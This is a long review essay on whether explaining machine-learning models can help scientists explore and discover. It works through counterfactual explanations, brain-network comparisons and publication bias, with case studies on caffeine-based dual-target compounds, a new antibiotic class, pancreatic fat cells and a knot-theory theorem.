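Zednik and Boelsen think counterfactuals can still suggest hypotheses, and offer a hypothetical example. Excess weight is a well-confirmed cause of type 2 diabetes, yet many overweight people never develop the disease. Suppose the tool showed that a person's predicted risk would fall only if they lost weight and also did not have sleep apnea. Scientists might then consider a narrower hypothesis, that excess weight causes diabetes only in people who also have sleep apnea, and adopt it if further experiments supported it.

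Such a suggestion could mislead them. Suppose, for example, that 40% of severely overweight people and 10% of moderately overweight people have diabetes, whether or not they have apnea. But apnea is more common in severely overweight people, and the medical records show only that a patient is overweight, not by how much.

| | With apnea | Without apnea |
|---|---|---|
| Severely overweight | 80 people, 32 with diabetes | 20 people, 8 with diabetes |
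| Moderately overweight | 20 people, 2 with diabetes | 80 people, 8 with diabetes |
| What the records show | 100 people, 34 with diabetes | 100 people, 16 with diabetes |

A network trained on these records will predict a risk of 34% for an overweight patient with apnea and 16% for one without. The counterfactual explanation will be that the risk would be 18 percentage points lower without the apnea. This is correct about the network, but treating the apnea would not prevent any cases of diabetes. The match test requires everything else to stay the same, but a researcher who changes one input to a network can hold only the other inputs constant, and the factor that matters here is not an input.

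The counterfactual in Zednik and Boelsen's case doesn't really support their narrower hypothesis either. If excess weight were dangerous only in combination with apnea, losing the weight alone would lower the risk. A tool that looks for the smallest change would need to alter both conditions only if either one could keep the risk high without the other. A researcher could find out what the network does by running it on all four combinations of weight and apnea.

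Another difficulty is that, for inputs with thousands of entries, such as images, a counterfactual explanation can also be an adversarial example. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly, sometimes invisibly, so that a network misclassifies it. Boge and colleagues summarise work by the philosopher Timo Freiesleben, who notes that people find both by solving the same basic optimisation problem. In his account, an adversarial example must fool the network, whereas a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original input. A scientist who studied an image that met both conditions could mistake the network's error for a clue about nature.

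Zednik and Boelsen also suggest using counterfactuals to look for new drugs and useful genetic modifications. These uses seem more promising than the diabetes example, because a chemist can often make and test the suggested compound. To test the suggestion about apnea, doctors would have to treat the apnea of some overweight patients, chosen at random, and wait to see how many developed diabetes.

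The 2020 preprint makes a stronger claim than its argument supports. Its abstract states that explanation methods can be used for causal inference, and the text adds that they might work even for systems such as the brain and the climate, which have too many variables and nonlinear relationships for traditional methods. Such inference assumes that the model is approximately true, which scientists usually don't know. The abstract of the 2022 article is more careful, referring to "starting points for future investigations of (potentially) causal relationships".

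*Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* reaches much the same conclusion about newer methods, which extract equations from a model for how each variable depends on others. The paper considers these equations a starting point for new explanations, even though they will often leave out confounders, which are hidden common causes like the severity of the excess weight in the table. Some of the equations will also be wrong, because machine-learning models tend to violate physical laws such as the conservation of energy.

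### Proposing how the brain might work

Cognitive scientists want to know which algorithms the brain uses to recognise objects, form memories or learn a language. They have many ways to test a proposed algorithm but no agreed way to come up with one. Zednik and Boelsen call cognitive modelling something of a "dark art", and think that explaining how neural networks work could make it more systematic. Many networks perform the same tasks as people and are trained on data that resemble what people see and hear, so a network might arrive at an algorithm similar to the brain's.

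Programmers choose the rule by which a network learns, but not the algorithm it ends up with, which someone has to work out afterwards. One way is to fit a surrogate model, such as a list of rules or a decision tree. Zednik and Boelsen point out that these models look much like the models of thinking that cognitive scientists wrote by hand between the 1960s and the 1980s, so researchers could propose them as hypotheses about how people think.

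Their main example is a different method, called representational similarity analysis. In 2016 Cichy and others used it to compare a network trained to categorise objects with the human brain. Comparing them directly is difficult, because no neuron in the network corresponds to any particular spot in the brain. The researchers got round this as follows:

1. They collected responses to 118 images of objects against real-world backgrounds, from each layer of the network and from people's brains. They measured the brains in two ways. Functional MRI shows where activity changes, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the brain's magnetic fields, shows when it changes, to the millisecond.
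2. For every pair of images, they calculated how different the two responses were. With 118 images there are 6,903 pairs, and the results fill a 118-by-118 table called a dissimilarity matrix. Each layer of the network had its own matrix, and so did each brain region and each millisecond of the MEG recording.
3. They compared the network's matrices with the brain's using a rank correlation. This is high if the pairs that are most alike for the network are also the most alike for the brain.

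The network's layers corresponded to the stages of human vision in both time and space. Cichy and his colleagues also reported new evidence that the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, plays a part in categorising objects. They suggested that the need to categorise objects may have shaped the organisation of the visual cortex, as it had shaped the network.

But two systems can produce the same matrix in different ways. Suppose a layer of a network responds only to fur, and a region of the brain responds only to eyes. Both will respond the same way to a cat and a dog, and the same way to a bus and a chair, but differently to a cat and a bus. The two matrices will match perfectly because the animals in these pictures have both fur and eyes, and the objects have neither. Adding pictures of a fur coat and a fish would reveal the difference. Researchers who use 118 images can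 rule out many such coincidences, but only those where some of the images show one feature without the other.

A dissimilarity matrix doesn't specify an algorithm, either. It records which images a system treats as alike, but not the steps that lead there. The result is more like a map that pairs stages in the network with stages in the brain, which is a reasonable guide to where neuroscientists should look next. Zednik and Boelsen optimistically say that the hypothesis seems likely to be confirmed, so explainable AI might contribute to explanation as well as exploration. A direct test of the parietal cortex's role would be to disrupt it briefly and see whether people become worse at categorising objects.

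Gabe Dupre, whose work Boge and colleagues also summarise, raises a related doubt about language. Many linguists want to describe competence, the stable ability that lets a person form and understand sentences. Language models such as GPT-3 learn from performance, which is what people say and write. The relation between the two is complicated, so a model could imitate human writing very well without having learned anything like the human ability. Similarly, Vafa and colleagues found that a network could predict orbits almost perfectly without behaving as if it had learned Newton's mechanics. The assumption that similar tasks lead to similar algorithms is a reason to compare networks with brains, but a weak reason to expect them to match.

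### What makes an exploratory result worth having

An exploratory result can be false and still useful. Suppose one gene in every 1,000 affects a certain disease, and a laboratory can test 20 genes a year. If the biologists choose genes at random, they can expect about one success in 50 years. Now suppose they explain a network and get a list on which one gene in 20 affects the disease. The list would be a terrible explanation of the disease, because 95% of it is wrong, but by testing genes from it the biologists can expect about one success a year.

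Sometimes a false hypothesis leads directly to a true one. The idea that acids halt scurvy was mistaken, but it was a good reason to give sailors lemons. *The sophist in the server*, a paper on language models, cites cases in which researchers followed up a hypothesis that a model had made up and found productive lines of research they might otherwise have missed.

Exploration can be a goal of its own even if it is also a step towards explanation and even if, as Boge thinks, the ultimate aim of science is to understand phenomena. One activity can serve another and still have its own standard of success. A geological survey serves mining, but a mining company judges it by how often drilling at the recommended sites finds metal worth mining, not by whether the geologists extract the metal themselves.

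Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, thought that it didn't matter where a hypothesis came from as long as scientists tested it severely. But exploration needs some standard, because scientists can't test everything. Each test uses up money, time and sometimes patients, so a hypothesis has to be promising enough to justify one. *The sophist in the server* warns that language models may produce plausible ideas faster than anyone can evaluate them, until choosing among ideas is as hard as having them. Explanation methods could easily cause the same problem, since they can rank thousands of inputs in an afternoon. If nobody ever follows up a result, calling it exploratory is just an excuse for not testing it.

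Seeming plausible to experts is not a good enough reason to choose a hypothesis. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* argues that people usually judge explanations of AI models by their plausibility, and that this falls short of normal scientific standards, which require an explanation to have testable consequences. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* describes two cases in which medical experts relied on plausibility and were wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but a series of clinical trials showed otherwise. Doctors also gave heart attack survivors drugs against irregular heartbeats, and the drugs increased deaths from irregular heartbeats.

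Researchers can make a simpler check before any experiment. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), a critique of how business researchers use explanation methods, recommends comparing explanations across several equally accurate models. If the explanations differ on which inputs matter, they probably depend on arbitrary choices made in building the models, and a hypothesis based on one of them is unlikely to be right. If they agree, the pattern is probably in the data, but it may not be causal. In the diabetes example, apnea would appear important in every accurate model trained on the records.

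The paper generally advises using post-hoc explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to validate them. A proposed hypothesis has to meet a much lower standard than the one Oh and Jin apply to claims about how a phenomenon works. They think such claims need more than a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it. Those two together may still be enough to justify an experiment.

### Looking where experts and models disagree

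*Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* (Mengaldo, 2025) proposes a similar role for explained models without using Gelfert's categories. It suggests concentrating on disagreements between models and experts. Researchers first train a model that predicts better than the best existing methods, then use an explanation method to find which parts of the data mattered most to its predictions, and compare these with what experts consider important. If the two agree, people have more reason to trust the model. If they differ, the experts may have missed something and should form a hypothesis about why those data matter.

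Requiring the model to outperform existing methods is sensible, because when a mediocre model relies on something that experts ignore, the model is most likely wrong. Mengaldo also requires the account of what the model uses to be accurate, reproducible and understandable to scientists, and assumes that the model has learned causal relationships. That is a very large assumption, and Mengaldo admits that if it fails, scientists may waste time explaining a spurious correlation.

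The example is a network that predicts heatwaves in the Indochina Peninsula from recent weather. According to the explanation ChatGPT wrote from the results, rising temperature was the main sign of a coming heatwave, high pressure and water vapour were secondary signs, and low rainfall mattered little. The last two days of data mattered most. These findings agree with what meteorologists already knew, so the example illustrates the procedure but not the divergence from existing knowledge that is supposed to make it valuable. Mengaldo also wonders whether the results would change with data on a larger area or different variables.

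Mengaldo describes two possible outcomes, new knowledge or nothing new. A referee of “Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science” points out a third, false "knowledge", and complains that the paper offers no way to tell it from real knowledge. The referee also notes that comparing a model with experts cannot show why the model used certain data, only why people think it did. Their explanation is a hypothesis that they then have to verify in the usual way.

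Requiring that scientists be able to understand the results also causes a problem. Mengaldo wants the features a model uses to connect to existing knowledge, but the referee replies that new knowledge might not connect to it very well. Gambhir and colleagues' definition of explainability has the same problem with discoveries. It may be enough for scientists to recognise what a feature refers to, such as the humidity over a certain sea, even if they have no theory yet of why it matters.

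Mengaldo finds some encouragement in the board game Go, where researchers have shown that human players improved after watching the program AlphaGo play. This is good evidence that people can learn from a model whose approach differs from theirs. But the players learned from AlphaGo's moves, not from an explanation of how it chose them, so the example supports exploring with models more than explaining them. Go players can also test a new move in their next game, while most scientists need far longer to test an idea.

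*AI4X Roadmap* (2025) also lists discovering new knowledge among the aims of explainable AI for science. Its section on explainable AI has the same university affiliations as Mengaldo's paper, so it adds little independent support. It does improve on Mengaldo's three requirements by listing causality as a fourth instead of assuming it.

### Can these tools narrow the search?

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that AI tools could narrow scientific exploration without scientists noticing, even though finding new hypotheses in a model feels like widening it. They point out that convenient methods influence which questions people ask. When online studies became popular in social science, for instance, researchers used more questionnaires and observed less behaviour, because questionnaires are easy to put online.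 AI tools work best on questions that researchers can express in numbers and answer by prediction. If such questions come to dominate a discipline, the result is what Messeri and Crockett call a monoculture of knowing, which is efficient but vulnerable, like a field planted with a single crop.

Scientists in a monoculture may have an illusion of exploratory breadth, believing that they are searching among all testable hypotheses when they are searching only among those that AI tools can test. The many new findings make this mistake harder to notice. According to *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026), a simulation study that builds on this idea, the danger extends to researchers who don't consciously defer to an AI system.

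Some evidence suggests that research using AI covers a narrower range of topics. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, of which it identified 310,957 that used AI. It represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space, with papers on similar topics close together, and measured how widely samples of papers were spread. The spread was typically 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI, and it was smaller in all six disciplines studied and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Where scientists adopted AI depended heavily on how much data was available, and hardly at all on funding or a topic's popularity.

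Scientists also have incentives to use AI. Those who used it published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations.

Hao and colleagues describe AI as shrinking the range of topics that scientists study, but their figures compare papers that used AI with papers that didn't. The AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total and may have added to other research without replacing any of it. Some of the difference might also come from shared vocabulary, since papers that use the same methods probably resemble each other even when their subjects differ. The comparison also doesn't separate researchers who explained their models from those who only wanted predictions.

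Mengaldo shares Messeri and Crockett's concerns and suggests that explaining models may reduce the risks. The referee suspects that it may increase them, because a researcher with a neat explanation may see no need to look further. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments that make this believable. People who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well felt that they understood it better themselves. The referee adds that explanation methods are also AI tools, so they too leave out any hypothesis that AI can't test.

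Both may be right, but about different kinds of narrowness. Explaining a model can draw attention to inputs that specialists had ignored, as when attributions led Klein and colleagues from beta cells to the fat cells around them. But it cannot draw attention to something nobody recorded. If ships' logs listed the weather, the route and the weeks at sea but not what the crew ate, no explanation of a network trained on them would lead researchers to fresh fruit. Messeri and Crockett recommend teams whose members have different training and experience. In this case, someone who had cooked on a ship might have thought to ask about the food.

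## Has exploring with explained models led to discoveries?

Explained models have led to a few discoveries that researchers then checked by other means. The clearest example is a theorem about knots. In drug research and medicine, explanations have pointed to a new class of antibiotics and a possible feature of type 2 diabetes. Another explanation pointed to something chemists already knew.

### Caffeine and drugs with two targets

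Some diseases might respond better to a drug that acts on two proteins, called its targets, but chemists know little about what allows a compound to act on both. Feldmann, Philipps and Bajorath (2021), in *Explainable machine learning predictions of dual-target compounds reveal characteristic structural features*, studied two proteins involved in brain disease, monoamine oxidase B (an enzyme that breaks down dopamine) and the A2A adenosine receptor. A public database listed 52 compounds that act on both and 5,498 known to act on only one.

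The researchers described each compound by the small groups of atoms in it, each extending up to two bonds from a central atom. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to distinguish dual-target compounds from the others. In one trial, the forest correctly classified 23 of the 26 dual-target compounds they had kept for testing and misclassified 85 of the 2,749 others.

To explain the forest, they calculated a Shapley value for each group of atoms. They took the five highest-scoring groups in each dual-target compound that the forest had classified correctly, and kept the ten that came up most often. In many compounds, these groups overlapped to outline caffeine. About half of the dual-target compounds (27 of 52) contained caffeine as a substructure, compared with about 2% of the single-target ones (135 of 5,498).

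This suggested that caffeine helps a compound act on both proteins. Feldmann and colleagues searched the literature and found that other chemists had already shown this for some caffeine derivatives. Boge and Mosig date those experiments to 2008 and say the compounds were clearly distinct from those the forest was trained on. They consider the Feldmann study a good example of how an explanation can lead to a testable claim about the world.

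It is a good example of a rediscovery. Pharmacologists also knew that the caffeine in coffee keeps people awake by blocking adenosine receptors. The earlier experiments may have shaped the database, since chemists who read about them had a reason to make more caffeine derivatives and test them on both proteins. The forest could then have partly learned which compounds chemists chose to test on both, much as Deep Patient may have learned which patients doctors chose to test.

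Feldmann and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Many of the 135 single-target compounds that contain caffeine may never have been tested on the second protein, and the team found published reports of weak activity against it for 17 of these compounds. The forest classified nearly all 135 as dual-target, so they account for most of its false alarms. Some may be unrecognised dual-target drugs, or caffeine may not be enough by itself to make a compound act on both proteins. A laboratory could find out by testing the compounds. Boge and Mosig suggest two other experiments, altering the caffeine part of a compound and comparing varied compounds with and without caffeine.

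Caffeine isn't a general sign of a dual-target compound, either. The researchers trained a second forest on compounds that act on monoamine oxidase B and a different enzyme, acetylcholinesterase. For this pair, the Shapley values highlighted a different substructure, coumarin, and each forest did no better than guessing on the other's compounds. Lamens and Bajorath later found, to their surprise, that models trained on compounds with one target could also predict compounds with several (*Explaining Accurate Predictions of Multitarget Compounds with Machine Learning Models*, 2023). Perhaps some dual-target compounds need no special substructure and combine what each target requires.

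### A new class of antibiotics

In 2023 Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues published a search for antibiotics against *Staphylococcus aureus*, including MRSA, the strains that resist methicillin and related drugs. According to the 2026 review *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research*, the team measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped bacteria growing and how toxic they were to human cells. They then trained graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, to predict both properties for 12,076,365 more compounds.

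To find the part of a molecule responsible for a high score, the explanation method started with a compound that the networks rated highly, trimmed atoms and rings from the edges, and ran the networks again on what was left. It searched through many ways of trimming and found a small piece that still scored highly on its own. The team called this piece a rationale and hypothesized that compounds sharing a rationale would form a class of antibiotics.

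They tested 283 compounds in the laboratory, and the ones that worked were disproportionately from the classes the rationales had suggested. One class killed MRSA and vancomycin-resistant enterococci, another group of drug-resistant bacteria. In mice with MRSA infections of the skin or thigh, a compound from this class reduced the number of bacteria about tenfold.

A rationale shows which part of a molecule is enough for the networks to give a high score, but that part may not be what harms the bacteria. A trimmed fragment can also differ greatly from the whole molecules the networks were trained on, which makes its score less trustworthy. The results in mice don't depend on the rationale being right, because they came from giving the compound to infected animals.

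The networks didn't show how the compounds work, either. The team investigated that in further experiments, and Wong told MIT News that they had "pretty strong evidence" that the compounds disrupt the proton motive force, a difference in charge and acidity across the bacterial membrane that a cell uses for energy. The team shared its findings with Phare Bio, a nonprofit Collins helped found, which planned to study the compounds' chemistry and possible use in patients.

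### Fat cells in the pancreas

The closest recent parallel in human biology is the work of Lukas Klein and colleagues on type 2 diabetes, in which attributions highlighted fat cells near the islets of the pancreas. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, the team turned the highlighted features into quantities they could measure in the tissue, including the distance from fat cells to islets, the density of scar tissue and the shapes of various structures. Their statistical models accounted for differences between groups of patients and between stains.

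The team had stained the tissue for six things, including fat cells, nerve fibres and three hormones. If they had stained only for insulin, the networks might never have led them to the fat cells. So the team already thought fat cells might matter before they trained any network, but they hadn't decided that the cells' distance from the islets would.

The difference in distance was statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence than a successful experiment. A pattern that helps a network classify one collection of tissue will probably show up when someone measures that collection, whether or not it holds elsewhere. Also, if a team tests 20 measurements unrelated to the disease, about one will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, unless the team corrects for the number of tests. Measuring the distance in new patients would be a better test. Goodfire's more recent finding about DNA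 fragments in Alzheimer's disease is at a similar stage.

An explanation often leads to nothing new. Boge and Mosig discuss a network that Sophia Wagner and others trained to recognise microsatellite instability, which results from faulty DNA repair and helps doctors predict whether a tumour will respond to immune therapy. The network's heat maps highlighted mucus-rich regions, which pathologists already associated with the condition. Boge and Mosig point out that this match didn't test the accepted mechanism, because the researchers had used that mechanism to interpret the maps.

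### A theorem about knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space. Its invariants are quantities that stay the same when the loop bends or stretches without being cut. Some invariants are geometric and describe the shape of the space around the knot. Others are algebraic, such as the signature, which is a whole number. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected an undiscovered connection between the two kinds.

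They trained a neural network to predict a knot's signature from a list of geometric invariants. The network was right for 78% of new knots, compared with 25% for a simple baseline, and was never off by more than 2. A connection between the signature and the geometric invariants therefore seemed likely, but the accuracy didn't show what it was.

For an explanation, they used a plain gradient method:

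importance of input i = average size of the slope of the loss with respect to input i

The average covers all the knots in the dataset. Three inputs stood out, and a new network that received only those three did as well as the original. Testing the new network was a useful check because attributions can be misleading.

All three describe a tube around the knot. If someone cuts the surface of the tube open and lays it flat, it forms a parallelogram. One side, of length λ, runs along the knot. The other side runs once around the tube, and it extends a distance a in the direction of the first side and b at right angles to it. The mathematicians on the team combined the three numbers into a new invariant, which they called the natural slope:

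slope = λ × a / (a² + b²)

The slope is zero for a rectangle and grows in size as the parallelogram leans over. It turned out to be close to twice the signature. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, give the measurements for two knots:

| Knot | λ | a | b | Slope | Twice the signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevedore knot | 3.928 | 0.724 | 1.016 | 1.8 | 0 |
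| 12a52 | 27.723 | −1.284 | 0.515 | −18.6 | −16 |

A simple linear model that used only the slope also predicted the signature correctly 78% of the time. The slope had captured everything the network had learned about the signature from the geometry.

The team first conjectured that the slope differs from twice the signature by at most a constant times the volume of the space around the knot, plus another constant. This volume is finite in the geometry they used. Several large datasets supported the conjecture. The team's data included about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million random knots drawn with 80 crossings.

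The conjecture was false. Suppose three strands of a knot run side by side in the same direction and are given q full twists. When q is large, the slope falls by about 9 with each further twist, while twice the signature falls by only about 8, so 1,000 extra twists widen the gap between them by about 1,000. The volume stays below a fixed limit, so enough twists will violate the conjecture whatever constants it uses. Random knots evidently contain too little twisting of this kind to reveal the problem, and the team had to build knots specially to find it.

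They then proved a revised version:

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

The injectivity radius measures how narrow the space around the knot is at its tightest point outside the tube. Heavy twisting makes it very small, which allows a larger gap. It had also been among the network's next most important inputs. The proof shows that some constant c works for every knot of the type the researchers studied, and their calculations suggest that 0.3 may be large enough.

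The same paper also reports a result in the mathematics of symmetry. A network learned to predict certain polynomials from large graphs, and attributions showed that edges of one type were unusually common in the parts of the graphs that mattered most to its predictions. This led the team to find a way of splitting each graph in two and to prove that the polynomial can be calculated from the pieces. They also proposed a stronger rule that would settle a conjecture then 40 years old. They checked the rule on about three million cases but did not prove it, and the work on knots is a good reason to be cautious about that kind of evidence.

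### Does opacity matter when a model only gives guidance?

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, uses the knot study to argue that a model's opacity can be irrelevant to whether a discovery is justified. The argument relies on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which people come up with an idea, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is correct.

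Duede says opacity causes trouble when scientists present a network's output as a finding, as with AlphaFold's predictions. The reasons for the finding are then inside the network, where nobody can properly evaluate them. But the mathematicians did not present their network's output as a finding. The network's accuracy gave them a reason to look for a connection, and the attributions gave them a reason to start with three particular invariants. The proof uses neither, so a mathematician who distrusts neural networks can still check it and accept the theorem.

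In Duede's view, the network's success on test data only has to be good enough evidence to justify spending time on one line of research instead of another. He doesn't claim that it is strong evidence for a theorem.

This is convincing about the theorem, but opacity still mattered to the search. Duede writes that scientists can make breakthroughs with "fully opaque" networks. The mathematicians' network wasn't fully opaque, because they used gradients to find which inputs it relied on. Without that step, they would have known that a connection probably existed but not where to look.

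The argument is also only as strong as the independent check. A proof is the best check. Testing a compound on infected mice is also largely independent of the network that suggested it. The check in the caffeine study is less clearly independent, because the earlier experiments that supported the hypothesis may have influenced which compounds were in the database. If the same choices by chemists shaped both the model and the evidence for its suggestion, the agreement between them is weaker evidence that the suggestion is right.

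Misleading guidance also does more harm in some fields than in others. A mathematician who follows a bad lead might lose a few weeks, while a company that develops the wrong drug could lose years and expose patients to a useless treatment. Duede is right that the network's opacity doesn't carry over to the final result, but someone choosing which drug to develop still has good reason to ask what the network's recommendation is based on.

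### What did the explanations add?

Some of these discoveries might have been possible with predictions alone, or with no network at all. In 2020 Collins's laboratory used a neural network to identify halicin, a structurally unfamiliar compound that killed several kinds of drug-resistant bacteria. The researchers tested compounds that the network scored highly, and didn't need to know why it did so. The rationales in the later study added a way to group promising compounds into classes. Grouping helps chemists, who can make variants of a shared structure, and the tests suggest that it also improved the choice of compounds.

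The most persuasive numbers for caffeine are the counts of compounds that contain it, which anyone with the database could have made. A program that listed the substructures most over-represented among the 52 dual-target compounds might well have put caffeine near the top. The researchers used the Shapley values to choose what to count, but nobody has shown that this worked better than the simpler method would have.

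In the diabetes study, comparing the accuracy of predictions from different stains is enough to show that beta cells are not the best guide to the disease. The explanations helped more with the distance between fat cells and islets, which is harder to discover from accuracy alone because a researcher first has to think of measuring it.

The explanation probably made the most difference in the knot study. The signature depends on the three inputs in a nonlinear way, so a table of simple correlations could have understated their importance. Even so, the mathematicians, not the network, invented the natural slope. They did so after looking at plots of the inputs the attributions had identified, and then found a straight-line relationship that didn't require the network.

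None of these studies compared the hypotheses that experts proposed for testing when given only a model's predictions with those that other experts proposed when also given explanations. Such an experiment would be expensive. Without it, we can see that explanations played a part in these discoveries, but not how often experts would have made them anyway.

### Are the published successes a fair sample?

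The published successes are probably not representative, because a theorem or a new class of antibiotics is easier to publish than a list of suggestions that came to nothing. In the natural sciences, few papers report that an experiment ruled out a cause suggested by an explained model, but such results are probably not rare in laboratories. The knot study is unusual in describing a conjecture that failed, and that may have been easier because the next one succeeded.

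Suppose 200 teams each test one hypothesis from an explained model, and 10 of the hypotheses are right. If 9 of the 10 successful teams publish but only 19 of the other 190 do, a reader will find 28 papers and a success rate of 32%, when the true rate is 5%. Nobody knows the real figures for explained models, so this example shows only how much selective publication could distort the success rate.

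The papers give little idea of how often the method fails. Davies and colleagues report two successes and warn that some mathematical relationships may be too hard for a network to learn, but they don't say how many other problems they tried. Feldmann and colleagues found four notable substructures across their two pairs of targets, and they report support from the literature for caffeine and coumarin but not for the other two, a thiazine ring and an acrylamide link. They also chose pairs of targets with at least 50 known dual-target compounds, which is sensible for a first trial but makes success more likely than for a little-studied pair.

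Philosophers then select again from the studies scientists publish. Boge and Mosig examine three main studies in detail, and only the caffeine study meets all their conditions for explaining something about the world. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* relies mainly on the diabetes study and says that more examples from other sciences would strengthen its case. These examples are reasonable choices for showing that explained models can contribute to science, but they can't show how often that happens.

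Selective reporting casts more doubt on some published successes than on others. A proof is valid however many conjectures failed before it, and the mice would have recovered just as well if the team had abandoned a hundred other compounds. A statistical association, such as the one between fat cells and diabetes, is more vulnerable because a chance result can look exactly like a real one if nobody reports the measurements that showed no association.

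The antibiotic study comes closest to providing the missing information, because the researchers tested compounds inside and outside the classes the rationales suggested and compared how often they worked. Other teams could do something similar by publishing every feature an explanation suggested before testing any, then testing a random selection alongside their favourites. If the suggested features succeeded no more often than features experts chose without the model, the explanation would have added little, even if one suggested feature led to a drug.

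## When does a fact about a model become evidence about nature?

In the knot and antibiotic studies, researchers settled the question with a proof or an experiment that didn't depend on the network. Often, though, researchers have only a model that predicts well and an accurate explanation of the model. Oh and Jin argue that these alone can never show how nature works, however good both become.

Oh and Jin describe a chain in which a model approximates a phenomenon and an explanation approximates the model. Researchers assess the model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens, and the explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither check involves comparing how the model works with how the phenomenon works. Yet a scientist who explains a model usually wants to learn about the phenomenon's structure, by which Oh and Jin mean its causes and mechanisms rather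 than regularities that are merely useful for prediction.

### Two inputs that always vary together

Suppose the old ships' logs record the crew's food as well as the weeks at sea. Every ship leaves port with enough fresh food for two weeks, so a ship that has been at sea for ten weeks has gone eight weeks without any. Two networks learn to predict the number of scurvy cases per 100 sailors on voyages longer than two weeks, and they end up computing different things:

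- Network A: cases = 4 × (weeks at sea − 2)
- Network B: cases = 4 × weeks without fresh food

Both networks predict 32 cases for the ship at ten weeks. They also make the same predictions for every other ship in the logs, so they are equally reliable, and collecting more logs of the same kind won't distinguish them. A faithful explanation attributes network A's predictions entirely to weeks at sea and network B's entirely to the lack of fresh food. Both explanations correctly describe their networks, but only the second points to the cause of scurvy.

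A voyage on which a supply ship brought the crew fresh food every two weeks could distinguish between the networks. Network A would still predict 32 cases at ten weeks, and network B would predict none. But such a voyage would be unusual, so somebody would have to arrange it, and nobody would think to do that without already suspecting that food might matter separately from time at sea.

Oh and Jin find a possible real example in the COVID-19 study. The networks that relied on letters in the X-rays did badly at new hospitals. A network that relied on patients' posture might not do badly there, because some differences in posture had the same relationship with the diagnosis in both of the study's datasets. If that relationship held at every hospital, no external test would reveal that the network relied on posture.

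A patient who has the disease but is lying or standing as healthy patients do would expose a network that relies on posture instead of signs of disease. If no such patient turns up, researchers have to create the case. They could add signs of disease to an image without changing the posture, which requires knowing what the disease looks like, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way, which requires knowing how the ward positions its patients. They can't learn either from the network's accuracy or from a faithful explanation of the network.

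### Perfect predictions

The problem remains even when a model has no misleading inputs and agrees with the phenomenon in every possible case. Suppose a bricklayer builds a triangular wall with one brick in the top row, two in the second, three in the third and so on. One program predicts the number of bricks in a wall of n rows by adding up the rows. Another calculates n × (n + 1) / 2. Both are right for every wall, but only the first resembles how the bricklayer builds it. A perfectly faithful account of the second program would describe a multiplication and a halving, which are not steps in building the wall.

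A researcher who happened to have the first program would come to believe something true about bricklaying. Oh and Jin call this luck, because the second program would have given equally good predictions and an equally faithful explanation but led the researcher to believe something false. A more detailed explanation wouldn't help, because tracing the circuits inside a network tells researchers more about the network without showing whether anything in nature works the same way.

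An explanation of a model can be some evidence about nature if researchers know how often similar explanations have been right. Oh and Jin write that a belief cannot be justified by credentials that would be equally good if it were false. Taken strictly, this would rule out medical tests as evidence, because a positive result looks the same whether or not the patient has the disease. Doctors still treat it as evidence because they know roughly how often it is wrong. Similarly, suppose researchers had explained 100 networks trained on phenomena with known causes, and the most important input was a cause in 60 of them. The explanation of a new network would then be some evidence about a cause. Oh and Jin could accept this, since they count evidence from systems with known structure as one kind of outside support. Researchers would have to get the track record from those 100 phenomena, because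 studying the new network could not reveal it.

### Claims about what is and what might be

Oh and Jin distinguish two ways of reading an explained model. The strong reading is that the explanation shows how the phenomenon actually works, while the weak reading is that it only suggests how the phenomenon might work, which gives scientists a hypothesis to investigate. Their argument rules out the strong reading unless researchers add something from outside the chain. Zednik and Boelsen's case for exploration relies on the weak reading.

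Even the weak reading needs support from outside the model. Suppose the clerks who kept the logs recorded long voyages in red ink, and a network that reads scanned pages relies on the ink colour, the weeks at sea and the food. A faithful explanation will list all three without distinguishing the ink from the others. A naval surgeon will ignore the ink because its colour can't make a sailor's gums bleed, but the surgeon knows this from medicine, not from the network.

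Oh and Jin would count a candidate hypothesis as supported if it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from systems whose structure scientists already know, or is testable. Testability is a low standard. Scientists could test whether red ink causes scurvy, but the test would not be worth running. This standard excludes explanations that nobody can turn into a claim about the world, but gives scientists little help in choosing among the rest.

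Nick Oh's earlier paper, *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, sounds much more optimistic. It calls the explanation of a model "our primary epistemic window" into complex phenomena, while the later paper warns about the scientist who "reads the explanation as a window onto the phenomenon".

The two papers conflict less than these phrases suggest. In the earlier one, scientific understanding comes from combining the model's behaviour, the explanation method, knowledge of the field and empirical testing. The last two come from outside the chain. The tissue measurements in the diabetes study, for example, could count as outside support under the later paper's account.

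Oh and Jin have dropped the earlier paper's comparison between explanations and readable models. They now insist that a readable model is a candidate description of the phenomenon, whereas an explanation describes another model and so is one step further from the phenomenon.

Oh and Jin do not say what counts as good outside support. Two earlier papers offer answers, one for claims about associations and one for claims about causes.

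### Using a model to estimate an association

*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, König and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two reasons for analysing a model. An auditor wants to learn about the model itself, for instance to find a bug, while a scientist wants to learn about the world and should choose a method that estimates a specific property of the world.

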